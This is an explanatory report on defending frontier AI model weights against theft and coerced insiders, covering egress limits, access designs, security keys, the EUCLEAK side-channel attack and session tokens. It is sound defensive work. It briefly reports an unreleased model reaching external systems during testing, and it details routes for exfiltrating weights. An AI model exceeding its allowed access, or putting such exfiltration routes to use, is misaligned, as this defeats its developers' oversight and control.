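When permissions expire, most engineers have no access for an attacker to use on any given day. The attacker has to make an engineer request access, which creates a record and gives a colleague a chance to question why she needs it. But attackers have a reason to threaten any engineer who can request access, so those engineers need other defences. Anthropic's February 2026 report, like the company's 2025 policy, still excludes such engineers from the threats ASL-3 protections are meant to stop.

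### How many people should have access

RAND's SL3 benchmark sets a separate cap for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the system limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. If nobody belonged to two groups, up to 170 people could have some form of special access.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether these numbers were low enough. Some insisted that no company could secure its weights without aggressively cutting the number of authorised people, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worth it.

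Limiting access to a smaller group helps against coercion. A company can get to know 20 people, explain what to do if someone threatens them, and notice when one of them is in trouble, which is much harder with several hundred. But a smaller group isn't enough on its own, because an attacker needs only one person. If any member can take the whole model, cutting the group from 100 people to 20 still leaves 20 people worth threatening, and makes it more obvious who they are. The cut also delays researchers every day, because they have to wait for one of the 20 to do things they used to do themselves.

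RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of this trade-off between security and productivity. A hundred researchers who can each extract only a tiny amount of data may pose less risk than ten who can each read the weight files. Limits on headcount should be strictest where one person can do the most harm, which is why RAND sets its lowest cap on the number of people who can copy the weights.

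### Using weights without reading the files

RAND's central rule at SL3 is that even authorised users should not have direct read access to any copy of the weights, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND offers three designs for doing this, and the security team can reject one or add others.

Design A keeps the weights inside the system and gives people only a few approved functions. The simplest is the public service, which takes in text and returns text. Researchers who want to train a model further need more. They could send numerical inputs through the model and receive the results from its last layer, then send back error signals for those results and receive the corresponding error signals for the inputs.

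The security team has to check each function for misuse, which is harder than checking that it doesn't copy the file. Even if a function returns only one weight at a time, a program can call it billions of times. RAND also warns against letting users choose their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. An engineer could write a formula whose score reveals the weights piece by piece.

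Design B lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits the total data that can leave. One connection carries code and data in, and a separate low-bandwidth connection carries results out. This gives researchers much more freedom than Design A, and the security team doesn't have to foresee every trick, because every program has to send its output through the same low-bandwidth connection.

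Design C removes the data limit and isolates the room instead. Engineers can do anything with the weights on a computer or network with no outside connections. Guards make sure no phone or storage device enters or leaves, so engineers can take out only what they remember or write on paper, which is negligible next to a terabyte. RAND considers this design promising for the most flexible work but expensive and difficult to scale, and notes that it may become harder to be sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

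All three designs would disrupt current research. RAND says that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give full access to the weights and so satisfy none of the designs. A company would have to rebuild those tools or move the people who use them into an isolated room.

### Working out an egress limit

Suppose a model takes up 1 TB and stores each weight as a 16-bit number. Models still perform decently with 4-bit weights, so a thief can shrink the file to about 250 GB before moving it.

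In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher has a quota of 1 GB of output a month. An attacker who coerces one researcher and uses her whole quota needs 250 months, about 21 years, to extract 250 GB of weights. By then the model will be worthless. RAND suggests a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota, for example 50. An attacker using all 50 accounts could take 50 GB a month and have all the weights in five months.

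An attacker is unlikely to coerce 50 researchers, but might coerce one administrator who can create accounts, raise quotas or act as other users, and so get the use of many quotas at once. Fifty quotas add up to 600 GB a year. For a 1 TB model, that is 60 times RAND's example of a total cap, which is 1% of the size of the weights a year, or 10 GB. RAND's other example, a connection limited to 400 KB an hour, lets out about 3.5 GB a year, well under that cap.

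The table applies RAND's example limits to the same model, including the limits for SL4 and SL5.

| Limit | Most data out in a year | Time to move 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One quota of 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 21 years |
| Fifty quotas of 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 5 months |
| 1% of the weights a year (SL3 example) | 10 GB | 25 years |
| One connection at 400 KB an hour (SL3 example) | 3.5 GB | 71 years |
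| 5% of the weights a year (SL4 example) | 50 GB | 5 years |
| 50 GB a month from an isolated network (SL5) | 600 GB | 5 months |

At SL5, several people must also review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and SL4's limits on network connections still apply, so SL5 is stricter than its figure alone suggests. The fixed figure also becomes stricter as models grow, because a model four times as large takes four times as long to steal through the same connection. Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in February 2026.

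RAND describes 400 KB an hour as about 100 bits per second, but it is nearly 900 bits, or about 110 bytes, per second. The hourly limit and the monthly quota also can't describe the same connection, because 400 KB an hour comes to only about 290 MB a month. A company should treat these numbers as separate illustrations and calculate its own.

That calculation should leave a wide margin. Many models consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the 4-bit copy is about 63 GB, which 50 full quotas would cover in less than six weeks. RAND advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively no more than a tenth of the size of the stored file. The 1% cap for a 1 TB model then falls to 1 GB a year. Fifty researchers sharing it equally would get about 1.7 MB each a month, roughly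 three novels of plain text. That is enough for summary figures and a few charts, but not for downloading records of a model's internal activity.

This helps explain why rate limits caused what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Either view can be right, depending on the system. A research server may need to send out very little, but a public service that gives a million answers a day at 2 KB each sends out about 730 GB a year, far above the 5% limit for our 1 TB model. The company could divide the traffic among many separate installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, but an attacker could then take data from several at once.

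There is a good case for strictly limiting how much data can leave a research server. The limit should cover all accounts together, because someone who controls several could otherwise combine their quotas and take too much. The people it restrains should not be able to change it. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through cables with limited capacity. Even a generous limit slows a theft, but that helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it.

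### The limits AI companies have announced

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. The controls limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block a transfer when unusual traffic suggests a theft. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to move the weights out undetected. It did not publish a rate, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for its models.

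To set a limit, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company that hasn't finished its inventory of routes could start by setting a trial limit, which will quickly reveal programs that nobody remembered.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic said the controls were still in place and made large thefts more time-consuming and easier to detect, a more modest claim than its 2025 goal. In the same report, it dropped the fixed lists of required controls in its earlier policies, which it had found too rigid. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as its existing ones but says its specific tools and methods may change. It also aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public roadmap doesn't give the current egress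 limit or a target for it.

Anthropic has also been testing isolated networks, the idea behind RAND's Design C. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years, according to its *Previous goals*. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, and it planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had not concentrated on the accompanying physical security. Without that, a coerced employee could still carry a storage device into the room, so the prototypes are better evidence of how isolation affects productivity than of how well it protects the weights.

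eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing. OpenAI says it has since isolated higher-risk work from the internet, so that a single compromised program should not be enough to gain unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI built these barriers to contain AI models and untrusted code, but they also restrict a coerced engineer who tries to send data out from the same system. The barriers control which systems can connect. Some connections have to stay open, so a company also needs an egress limit to cap how much data can pass through them.

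### Research speed and OpenAI's shared repository

Access limits slow people down, and AI companies compete on speed. A November 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express, described this conflict at OpenAI. The company stored most of its code in a single repository. Five people familiar with its practices said that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

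Some employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense.

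OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only some of its code and not the weights. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. According to one of Reuters' sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

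If OpenAI's account is right, a coerced engineer could not have taken a model from the shared repository. She could still have helped an attacker a good deal, since code can show how systems fit together and which ones are worth attacking. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but The Indian Express notes that AI agents can now search that much material. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and got into some internal systems, including the repository. Broad access to code therefore makes many more people worth threatening than the few who can reach the weights.

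Internal search tools can have the same effect. A court filing alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former engineer accused of planting a recording device, used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. A search tool should therefore return only documents the user already has permission to open.

The employees who wanted an open repository had a valid point. AI research grew out of universities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open culture because it attracts staff and leads to breakthroughs. Restricting access to the weights reduces that openness less than restricting ideas does, because most researchers can do their work through an interface without reading a weight file. It is therefore sensible to start with strict limits on the weights.

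### What egress limits cannot hold back

A company can enforce every limit in this section and still lose the methods it used to build the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and know-how that make AI systems work better or cost less. An employee can pass one on in a brief conversation or a few lines of code. At 400 KB an hour, a 3 KB description of a training method would get through RAND's narrow connection in less than half a minute.

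Such a description can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival who learns several years' worth of methods can skip much of the research, but still needs the data and computers to train a model.

Coercion is particularly well suited to stealing know-how. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible for every category of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. The employee doesn't have to log in to anything, so there may be no request for a colleague to question or transfer to block.

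The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have the complete picture. A threatened researcher can then reveal only her own part. At the lower levels this mostly extends ordinary need-to-know rules. At the highest levels it could involve isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because the rules have to cover conversations as well as computers. They accept that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its insights.

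## Logging in with a hardware security key

Access limits work only if the system can verify who is making a request. An attacker who logs in as an engineer gets all of her permissions, and the easiest way to log in as her is often to trick her into typing her password on a fake login page. A security key defeats this trick because its response is valid only for the real site.

Security keys use FIDO2, a set of open standards. Web Authentication (WebAuthn) covers the exchange between a website and a browser, and the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP) covers the exchange between the browser and the key. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed the third version of WebAuthn in August 2026. This version remains compatible with the first two, according to the blog self-issued.

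### Registering a key

Registration links a security key to one account on one site. At a company, that site is usually the identity provider. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The server sends the browser a random challenge, the account's details and the site's identifier, which is a domain name.
2. The browser checks that the page making the request belongs to that domain, then passes the request to the security key.
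3. The engineer touches the key and, if the site requires it, enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
4. The key generates two linked numbers for this account, a private key and a public key.
5. The key returns the public key, a label for the new credential and, in most cases, evidence of what kind of device it is.
6. The server stores the public key with the engineer's account.

Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but making one requires the private key. A thief who copies the server's database therefore can't use it to log in.

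The device makes a new key pair for every account, which could quickly fill its small memory. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, describes how Google's original design avoids this by storing the private keys with the site. The device first encrypts each private key with a secret that stays inside it, so the key never leaves the device in readable form. The site keeps the encrypted copy and sends it back at each login.

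Registration is sensitive because whoever registers a key for the engineer's account can log in as her from then on. In W3C's example for employers, the company mails each employee a key that it has already set up and sends a temporary PIN by another route, so someone who intercepts the parcel doesn't get the PIN.

### What the key signs at login

When the engineer logs in, the server sends a new random challenge. The browser puts the challenge into a short record with the type of request and the address of the requesting page, which the page cannot change. The browser then computes a hash of this record, a 32-byte value that would be completely different if anyone altered the record. It sends the hash and the site's identifier to the security key.

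The key looks for a credential that belongs to that site. If it finds one, it waits for a touch, checks the PIN or fingerprint if the site requires one, and signs two pieces of data joined end to end:

signature = Sign(private key, device data ‖ hash of browser record)

In an ordinary login this comes to 69 bytes.

| Signed field | Size | What the server learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the site's identifier | 32 bytes | The credential belongs to this site |
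| Flags | 1 byte | Whether someone touched the key, whether it checked a PIN or fingerprint, and whether the credential can be copied to other devices |
| Signature counter | 4 bytes | Whether the count has risen since the last login, since a repeated or lower number may mean that someone has cloned the key |
| Hash of the browser's record | 32 bytes | The signature answers this challenge and came from a page at the right address |

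The server verifies the signature with the stored public key and checks each field. If everything matches, it logs the engineer in.

Suppose an attacker copies the company's login page to a similar address, then gets a genuine challenge from the real page and passes it to the engineer through the fake one. If the fake page requests the company's credential, the browser refuses because the page is at the wrong address. If it requests a credential for its own address, the key has none. Even if the engineer had registered her key with the fake site, the key would sign with a different private key and include the wrong site identifier. The attacker can't change the signed fields without invalidating the signature, and can't reuse an old signature because each login has a new challenge.

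This protection works even if the engineer doesn't notice that the address is wrong. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its 2025 guidelines, defines phishing resistance as a login method's ability to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance.

Malicious software that controls the engineer's laptop can still ask the key to sign for the real site, and she may touch it thinking the request is her own. Most security keys have no screen, so she can't check what she is approving. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that a clever attacker could change the details of a transaction this way, but only if the user touched the key.

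A company can also weaken the address check by accident. The W3C standard lets a page use a credential registered for its parent domain. If a company registers keys for its whole domain, an attacker who takes over a neglected page on that domain may be able to request a login. It is safer to register keys for the login page's own address and have the server reject logins from any other address.

The address check also relies on certificates, the electronic documents that prove a site owns its domain name. NIST therefore considers the check slightly weaker than tying each signature to one encrypted connection, as US government smart cards do, but accepts both as phishing-resistant. A fraudulent certificate is much harder to get than a lookalike address, so for most companies this difference matters less than whether every system requires the key.

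### How other login methods compare

A passkey is a FIDO2 credential that can replace a password. A synced passkey is copied between its owner's devices, usually through a cloud account, while a device-bound passkey stays on one piece of hardware, such as a security key. Both resist phishing, but a device-bound passkey is harder to copy.

| Method | Phishing | Copying | Theft of the device | Coercion |
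|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A fake page captures it | Anyone who learns it can use it | No device to steal | Owner can say it over the phone |
| Code by text message | A fake page passes it on | An attacker who takes over the phone number receives the codes | A locked phone may still display the code | Owner can read it out over the phone |
| Code from an app | A fake page passes it on | The secret behind the codes is on both the phone and the server | Thief has to unlock the phone | Owner can read it out over the phone |
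| Push approval | Owner may approve the attacker's login | Depends on the app | Thief has to unlock the phone | Owner can approve a distant attacker's login |
| Synced passkey | Resistant | An attacker who gets into the cloud account may obtain it | Thief has to unlock one of several devices | Owner can log in, or give up a device or the cloud account |
| Device-bound security key | Resistant | Very difficult | Thief needs the PIN or fingerprint, if the site requires one | Owner can log in, or give up the key and PIN |

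One-time codes don't prevent phishing because nothing ties a code to the login for which it was made. An attacker can collect the code through a fake page and use it on the real site before it expires. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (Mattukat and Lichter, 2026) describes codes from a dedicated hardware token as phishing-resistant, but NIST rejects that description for any code typed in by hand. NIST is right, because a dedicated token protects the secret that generates the codes, but an attacker can relay a code from the token as easily as one from a phone.

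Push approvals send a request to the user's phone. Attackers who already have the user's password have sent request after request until the user accepted one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts the version in which the user only compares two codes and taps a button. The user now has to transfer a code from one device to the other, which shows that they are taking part in the login, but NIST still doesn't count the method as phishing-resistant.

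Every method in the table fails if an attacker can force the user to cooperate, but some make coercion easier. An attacker on another continent can threaten an engineer by phone, have her read out a password and a code, and log in within a minute. With a device-bound key, the attacker has to get the device or make her log in herself. Both take longer and give her more chances to get help.

### Attestation and NIST's highest level

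A company that issues security keys can use attestation to check that staff are using those keys and not a synced passkey on a personal phone. During registration, the device can sign the new public key with a second private key that the manufacturer installed, and supply a certificate identifying the make and model. The server checks the certificate and can reject any device that the company hasn't approved.

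To protect privacy, Lang and colleagues recommended that each batch of devices share one attestation key. A site can then recognise the model without tracking individual users, and can block the batch if someone discovers a flaw. For workplaces, W3C also allows certificates that contain a unique serial number. If an attacker forces an engineer to add a key to her account, a company that accepts only the serial numbers of keys it has issued will reject it, even if it is a genuine device of an approved model.

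Attestation doesn't always reach the server. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2019) noted that Chrome largely disabled attestation for privacy reasons. A company that relies on it should try to register an unapproved device and check that the system refuses it.

NIST divides logins into three levels of assurance. The highest, which NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* calls AAL3, requires:

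- a private key that no one can export from the device, which rules out synced passkeys
- resistance to phishing and to the reuse of old responses
- a second factor, such as a PIN, fingerprint or password
- a deliberate action, such as a touch, at every login
- a new login at least every 12 hours, and preferably after 15 minutes of inactivity.

A security key with a PIN can meet all of these requirements if the company configures its systems properly. A touch without a PIN or password is not enough, because anyone who picks up the key can touch it. AAL3 is a sensible minimum for access to model weights, and companies can meet it with products already on sale. They also have to protect the session after login and the process for replacing a lost key, since an attacker may find either easier to exploit than the login itself.

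### The evidence from Google and Cloudflare

Lang and colleagues, all at Google, studied a two-year deployment that began inside the company and gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees. They compared the keys with the one-time codes staff had used before, most of which came from a similar USB device.

The keys were easier to use than one-time codes. In login records from an arbitrary two-day period, 3% of logins with codes failed, and none of those with keys did. Logging in with a key was also faster. Throughout the study, support staff received fewer requests per user about keys than about codes, and Google's support organisation estimated that switching saved thousands of hours a year. Google bought about two keys per employee, more devices than before, but judged that the savings justified the expense.

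Lang and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks the keys stopped. They said this benefit was hard to quantify because it consisted of things that did not happen. Their results are good evidence that a large company can give security keys to its whole staff without slowing them down, but they don't show how much safer the company became.

Google required all employees to use security keys from early 2017. By 2019, it had not discovered any theft of corporate credentials since the requirement began, according to Dauterman and colleagues, two of whom had Google affiliations. Yubico, which makes the keys and helped Google develop the standard, similarly says that there have been no confirmed account takeovers since the deployment. Neither source gives the number of serious attempts, without which it is hard to judge how much protection the keys provided.

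An attack on the internet company Cloudflare gives more direct evidence. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) reports that at least 76 employees received text messages within one minute on July 20, 2022. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page asked for a one-time code and immediately sent the attacker everything people typed, so it would have worked against many companies that use codes.

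Three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried to log in with these passwords, and Cloudflare's records show that they were correct but the logins failed because the attacker lacked the security keys. Cloudflare found no sign that the attacker got into any system. Around the same time, a very similar attack compromised the communications company Twilio.

This was close to a direct test, since the attacker had real passwords and the security key stopped the login. But it was only one attack, and Cloudflare had other defences, including software that it says would have blocked the remote-control program the fake page tried to install. The comparison with Twilio is suggestive, but the two companies may have differed in much more than their login methods.

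Company reports like these lack a comparison group of similar staff who kept the old method and faced the same attacks. A company can count only the thefts it discovers, and one with an embarrassing failure has less reason to publish. Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits in its report, and Google helped design the keys it evaluated. There is still a strong case that security keys protect against phishing, because the way the protocol works should make a fake page fail, and Cloudflare's records show a real one failing that way.

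The Cloudflare attacker relied on deception, so none of this is evidence about coercion. But some of the messages went to employees' relatives, and Cloudflare couldn't work out how the attacker had compiled the list of phone numbers. This is worrying because someone planning to threaten an employee's family would need the same kind of information.

### Security keys at AI companies

Anthropic requires a physical security key for access to model weights, but AI companies otherwise publish little about how their staff log in. The clearest public claim about OpenAI comes from a supplier, Yubico. Its *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* says that OpenAI protects its infrastructure and employees the same way it protects customers who use Yubico's keys. Yubico has a commercial interest in that claim and doesn't specify whether every employee has to use a key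 or which systems require one.

OpenAI has published much more about customer accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (April 2026) announced an optional setting that turns off passwords and requires a passkey or security key. The setting also shortens sessions and blocks account recovery by email or text message. From June 1, OpenAI made it compulsory for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who used its most capable and permissive cyber models. The programme gives vetted security researchers and organisations access to capabilities that OpenAI restricts on ordinary accounts. At that stage, members could still use a passkey stored in software.

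In July, OpenAI announced a stricter rule that took effect on September 1. Individual members now need a hardware-backed passkey, and those without one return to the standard level of model access (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*). They can use any compatible FIDO security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members also verify their identity with a government ID. Under OpenAI's April terms, organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing.

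The rule protects customer accounts, not model servers. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* describes the people the rule covers as vetted researchers who use the models for authorised defensive work. A thief who takes over one of their accounts can query a powerful model but can't copy its weights. The rule should make stolen accounts harder to resell, but it doesn't show how OpenAI controls an engineer's access to the weights. It also can't stop someone from forcing a verified researcher to use the model on their behalf.

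### Flaws in the devices

A device-bound key is secure only if nobody can extract the private key. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab showed that an attack he named EUCLEAK could extract private keys from many devices in Yubico's popular YubiKey 5 series. The flaw was in software from Infineon, which made the chips inside the devices.

The keys used a common signature method called ECDSA, which picks a new secret number, k, for every signature. If h is the hash of the message, d the private key and n a fixed public number, the signature consists of a number r, which the device computes from k, and a number s:

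s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

Infineon's software took slightly different amounts of time to compute k⁻¹, depending on the secret values involved. Roche placed a probe next to the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it signed, and used the timing differences to work out k. Attacks like this, which exploit a device's physical behaviour rather than its mathematics, are called side-channel attacks.

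EUCLEAK was difficult to carry out. The attacker needed the device for at least a few minutes, had to open its casing, and used equipment costing about $11,000. They also needed the victim's password or PIN if the site required one, and had to return the device looking untampered with before its owner noticed it was missing. An intelligence agency could do all this, though it is too much trouble for an ordinary thief.

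Yubico fixed the problem in firmware version 5.7, released in May 2024, by replacing Infineon's software with its own. It can't update the firmware on keys it has already sold, so older keys remain vulnerable. Roche advised that using a vulnerable key was still safer than using none. That is right for most staff, but a company worried about state attackers should replace the older keys of anyone who can access the weights.

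NIST recommends keys that have passed independent security testing and says those used at AAL3 should resist side-channel attacks. Testing is worth having but can miss flaws. The flaw behind EUCLEAK went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level security certifications of products that used Infineon's software.

The signature counter may reveal a cloned key. Suppose an attacker copies an engineer's key when its count is 500, then logs in with the copy, which sends 501. When the engineer next logs in, her key also sends 501, so the server can detect that the count hasn't risen. By then the attacker has already logged in, and the server can't tell from the repeated count which device is the copy. Some devices don't use a counter and always send zero.

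A manufacturer, or someone who tampers with devices during production, could also deliberately build in a weakness. A malicious device could generate private keys that the attacker already knows, or hide pieces of a private key in the random-looking numbers in its signatures. Attestation doesn't help if the manufacturer is responsible, because the device is genuine.

Dauterman and colleagues designed True2F to address this problem by having the browser check the device's work. During setup, the device and the browser generate a master key pair together, so the device can't use one chosen in advance. The browser keeps only the public half. The device derives a separate key pair for each site from the master pair, and the browser can verify that it did so correctly. The browser also helps choose the random number in every signature, so the device can't hide information there. An attacker would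 then have to compromise both the computer and the security key to steal the private key.

The extra checks add little time to a login, which took 57 milliseconds on the prototype, compared with 23 for the ordinary protocol. Websites don't have to change, but browsers and the key's firmware do, so a company can't add True2F to keys whose firmware is fixed. True2F also doesn't protect against information leaking outside the protocol's messages, such as through the timing of a chip's operations, so it would not have prevented EUCLEAK.

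### The key under coercion

A PIN gives good protection if someone steals the key but can't force its owner to reveal the PIN. NIST requires the device to disable itself after at most ten wrong guesses in a row. With ten tries, a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a four-digit PIN. The thief's odds are better if the owner picked a birthday or 123456, so the company should block obvious choices.

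The PIN matters even more when staff leave the key in their laptop, because anyone who steals the laptop also gets the key. Leaving it there is convenient, and most Google employees in the study by Lang and colleagues received a tiny key designed to stay in the USB port.

If the attacker has the key's owner as well as the key, the PIN adds almost no protection, because the attacker can demand it from her or make her log in herself. She might give a wrong PIN, but the attacker will find out at the first attempt and may hurt her.

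The attacker may not have to be nearby. A threatened engineer can install remote-control software, like the program that Cloudflare's attacker tried to deliver, and touch her key whenever the attacker needs a signature. Blocking such software on company laptops prevents this, but the attacker can still dictate commands to her over the phone.

A company could keep the keys that give access to weights in a guarded office, so that staff never take them home. An attacker who broke into an engineer's house at night then couldn't make her log in from there. The attacker would have to send her to work while holding someone she loves hostage, as the robbers did with the managers in the Northern Bank case. That would be riskier, because she would be away from the attacker and among colleagues who might notice that something was wrong. However, repairs at night would be slower, and the company would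 need enough staff on site to deal with emergencies.

Biometrics don't solve the problem. With a fingerprint, the engineer has no secret to give away over the phone, but an attacker who is with her can force her finger onto the sensor, or use it while she is asleep or unconscious. A PIN at least requires her to be awake and to cooperate. Face recognition can be worse, because a camera may recognise someone who doesn't mean to log in. NIST therefore requires a separate action, such as pressing a button, when a face scan alone doesn't show intent.

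Fingerprints aren't necessarily stronger than PINs against ordinary thieves either. NIST allows a biometric system to accept the wrong person once in 10,000 tries, and allows up to 50 failed tries, or 100 if the system can detect fakes. If each try were independent, a thief would have about a 1 in 200 chance of getting in within 50 tries, much higher than the chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN. Good sensors may do better than this minimum. NIST also requires systems to offer an alternative to biometrics, partly because fingerprint readers don't work for everyone. If that alternative is a PIN, an attacker can demand it instead.

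Other biometric systems keep checking after login. Mattukat and Lichter describe one that learns how a person normally uses their device and compares this with their behaviour throughout a session. It might detect an attacker taking over the engineer's keyboard. If she is forced to type herself, it would have to detect the coercion from changes in her behaviour, which has the same difficulty as the heart-rate and brain-wave login in *Chill-Pass*. A covert alarm at login, like the one in *Ask for Alice*, is more promising.

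## Protecting sessions, account recovery and spare keys

A security key protects only the moment of login. After an engineer logs in with the key, her laptop holds a session token that other systems accept without it, often for hours. She may also lose the key, and the process for replacing it gives an attacker another way in. The key needs a person's touch, so programs that run on a model server log in by other means. An attacker who can't defeat the key will look for a weakness in the session token, the replacement process or the way programs log in.

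### From a touch to a session on a model server

Engineers usually manage servers through SSH (Secure Shell), which opens an encrypted command line on a remote machine. A company can use security keys with SSH in two ways.

One is single sign-on, in which a single login at the identity provider opens many systems. The login leads to a short-lived SSH certificate:

1. The engineer's laptop generates a temporary pair of SSH keys, one private and one public.
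2. The identity provider asks her to log in, and she touches her security key.
3. The identity provider gives her browser a session token and confirms her identity to the company's certificate authority, the server that issues SSH certificates.
4. The certificate authority looks up her permissions and signs a certificate for the temporary public key. The certificate states which accounts she may use and when it expires, perhaps in an hour.
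5. The laptop presents the certificate to the model server and proves that it holds the matching private key. The model server checks the signature and the expiry time, then opens the connection.

She uses the security key only in step 2. Someone who copies the session token from her browser may be able to request new certificates with it. Someone who copies the certificate and its temporary private key can connect until the certificate expires. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, checks the certificate only when a connection opens, so a connection opened a minute before expiry can stay open all day unless the server closes it.

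The other way is to keep the SSH private key on the security key, which OpenSSH has supported since 2020. The laptop stores a small file that is useless without the security key. Each time the engineer opens a connection, she touches the security key, and enters a PIN if the server requires one, before it signs data unique to that connection. But the model server checks her key only against its own list of public keys. It doesn't check with the identity provider that her laptop is healthy or that she still works at the company, so if the company forgets to delete her key from a server, she can still get into that server after she leaves.

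A company can have its certificate authority issue short-lived certificates for SSH keys that stay on the security key. The authority then sets when permission to connect expires, and every new connection requires the device. For model servers, this is better than using short-lived certificates or hardware-held keys alone, but it doesn't protect connections that are already open.

| What exists after login | Can someone use it without the security key? | Main remedy |
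|---|---|---|
| Session token in the browser | Yes, possibly to get new certificates | Tie it to the laptop, and require a touch for each certificate |
| Certificate with a temporary private key | Yes, until it expires | Make it expire in minutes, and keep the private key in the laptop's security chip |
| Certificate for an SSH key on the security key | No, each new connection needs a touch | Require the PIN as well |
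| Open SSH connection | Yes, by anyone who controls the laptop | Have the server close it after a fixed time |

### Making a stolen token less useful

Short token lifetimes are the simplest remedy, because a stolen token soon expires even if nobody notices the theft. The company also doesn't have to rely on getting a cancellation order to every system.

Binding a session token to one laptop protects the token until it expires. At login, the laptop generates a private key inside its security chip, and the server links the token to the matching public key. The laptop must then prove regularly that it still has the private key. If someone copies the token to another computer, that computer can't provide the proof. Binding doesn't help if the attacker controls the laptop, because the attacker can use the token there.

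Managed devices help with that, because an attacker will find it harder to install a program that steals tokens or takes over an open connection if the company controls what software can run on the laptop. A capable attacker may still get past these measures, so the most sensitive actions should require a fresh touch of the key, even during a valid session. These actions include changing permissions, adding a security key to an account, and starting any program that can read the weights.

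Each fresh touch of the security key should approve one particular action. The server can build the challenge from the details of the request, so that the signature is valid only for that action, such as restarting one service. Most keys have no screen, so malicious software could still swap in a different request without the user noticing. Showing the request on a second managed device would make this much harder.

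### Eight hours against 60 seconds

RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for hardware authentication for every interaction, or for any action attempted after a short period such as 60 seconds. NIST's highest level of assurance allows a session to last up to 12 hours, so a company can satisfy NIST and still fall far short of RAND's benchmark.

Many companies let staff log in once for the working day. An attacker who steals an eight-hour token at a random point in its life can use it for another four hours on average, compared with 30 seconds for a 60-second window. How much this matters depends on how fast data can leave. The table shows how much a thief could move through three connections at full speed, assuming the transfer stops when the session ends.

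| Outgoing connection | In 60 seconds | In eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour, RAND's SL3 example | 7 KB | 3.2 MB |
| 1 gigabit a second | 7.5 GB | 3.6 TB |
| 100 gigabits a second | 750 GB | 360 TB |

A compressed copy of a 1 TB model takes up about 250 GB. A thief would need 33 minutes to move it over the 1-gigabit connection, so an eight-hour token gives more than enough time, while a 60-second window allows only 3% of the file to be copied. Over a 100-gigabit connection, which is common inside data centres, the whole copy would take 20 seconds, so a short window can't replace an egress limit. A minute is also plenty of time to create a new account or plant a program that lets the attacker back in, so each of these actions needs a separate touch of the security key.

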